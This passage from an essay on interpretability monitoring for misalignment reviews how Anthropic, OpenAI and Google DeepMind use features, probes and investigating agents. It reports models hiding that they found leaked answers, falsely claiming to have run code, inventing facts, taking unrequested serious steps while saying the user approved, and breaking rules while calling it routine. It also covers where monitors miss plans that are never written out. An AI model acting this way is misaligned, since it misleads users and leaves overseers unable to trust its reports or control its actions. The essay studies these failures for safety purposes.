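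Ordinary behavioural tests can also supply the rates that the case studies lack. In the September 2026 card, Anthropic describes coding tasks where the solution was available in the files, for example in a newer release of the same package. Mythos 5.1 used such a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so even more often. This is milder than the database case, because nobody had forbidden the model to look at these files. But keeping quiet about a found answer is evidently so common that a monitor with a quota of 1% would miss most cases.

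### Later Claude models

By September, Anthropic's published method had changed. For Claude Opus 5, and then for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave a Claude-based investigating agent an NLA. The agent searched transcripts for places where the model's internal state differed from what it said or went beyond what it did. Claude clustered the findings, and people reviewed them. The Mythos 5.1 card's account of this work doesn't mention dictionary features.

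The order of work had also changed. On Mythos Preview, researchers used features to choose which transcripts to examine. On Mythos 5.1, behavioural monitoring had already flagged the transcripts as concerning, and the NLA helped to explain them. This kind of investigation can explain a model's suspicious behaviour, but it will seldom find misconduct that looked innocent.

Anthropic reports ten patterns, mostly from an early version of the model. In several of them the model seemed to know something that it didn't say:

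- It left out a caveat that it considered important.
- It presented something invented as fact.
- It took a serious step that the user hadn't asked for, while representing the user as having approved it.
- It broke a rule, represented this as wrong, and described it as routine.

One example helps distinguish a lie from a hallucination. In a chat where the model couldn't run code, it wrote two strategies for the computer opponent in a browser game and told the user that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". Knowing that it couldn't run code was enough to tell that this was false, but the model might have lost track of what it had done. At those words, the NLA produced descriptions in which the model had never run the experiment and was inventing a story about having done so.

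These descriptions are more specific than any feature label in the Mythos Preview episodes. A "deception" feature might fire because the reply was about an opponent's tricks, but these descriptions identify the false claim and the model as its source. The caution about the method still applies, since the activations would contain the fact that there was no code tool even if the model didn't use that fact. There are again no error rates. Anthropic rated each pattern on a five-point scale for how much the internal evidence revealed about the model's motives, and found no sign of significant misalignment in any of them.

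In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of models by breaking them down into interpretable components, which is what dictionaries are for. The team now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two of its priorities are catching misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

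Part of the reason is that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. A monitor that reads only text would have caught the widened margin of error in the database case, but it could miss the same trick if a model planned it without writing the plan down.

Anthropic has continued to work on features. Its June 2026 research update included work on a new "turn-averaged" kind of SAE, which it presented as preliminary. A monitor also requires only a few features that pick out the right transcripts, not a complete breakdown of the model.

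### Probes at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's internal monitoring divides the work much as Anthropic's feature pipeline does. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), activation probes form the first layer, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. In both systems, later stages interpret what the activation readings flag. The word "probe" could refer to a probe on raw activations or on dictionary features, and OpenAI has experimented with both. The company tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat it. Testing Anthropic's features on recorded incidents and simulated attacks would also show how many cover-ups they miss.

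Google DeepMind moved away from reverse-engineering earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Smith and seven colleagues wrote in December 2025, describes a turn over the previous year towards problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. Google's cyberattack probes for Gemini are more like the features for dangerous content than those for concealment, because they monitor what the user is asking for, not whether Gemini is being honest.
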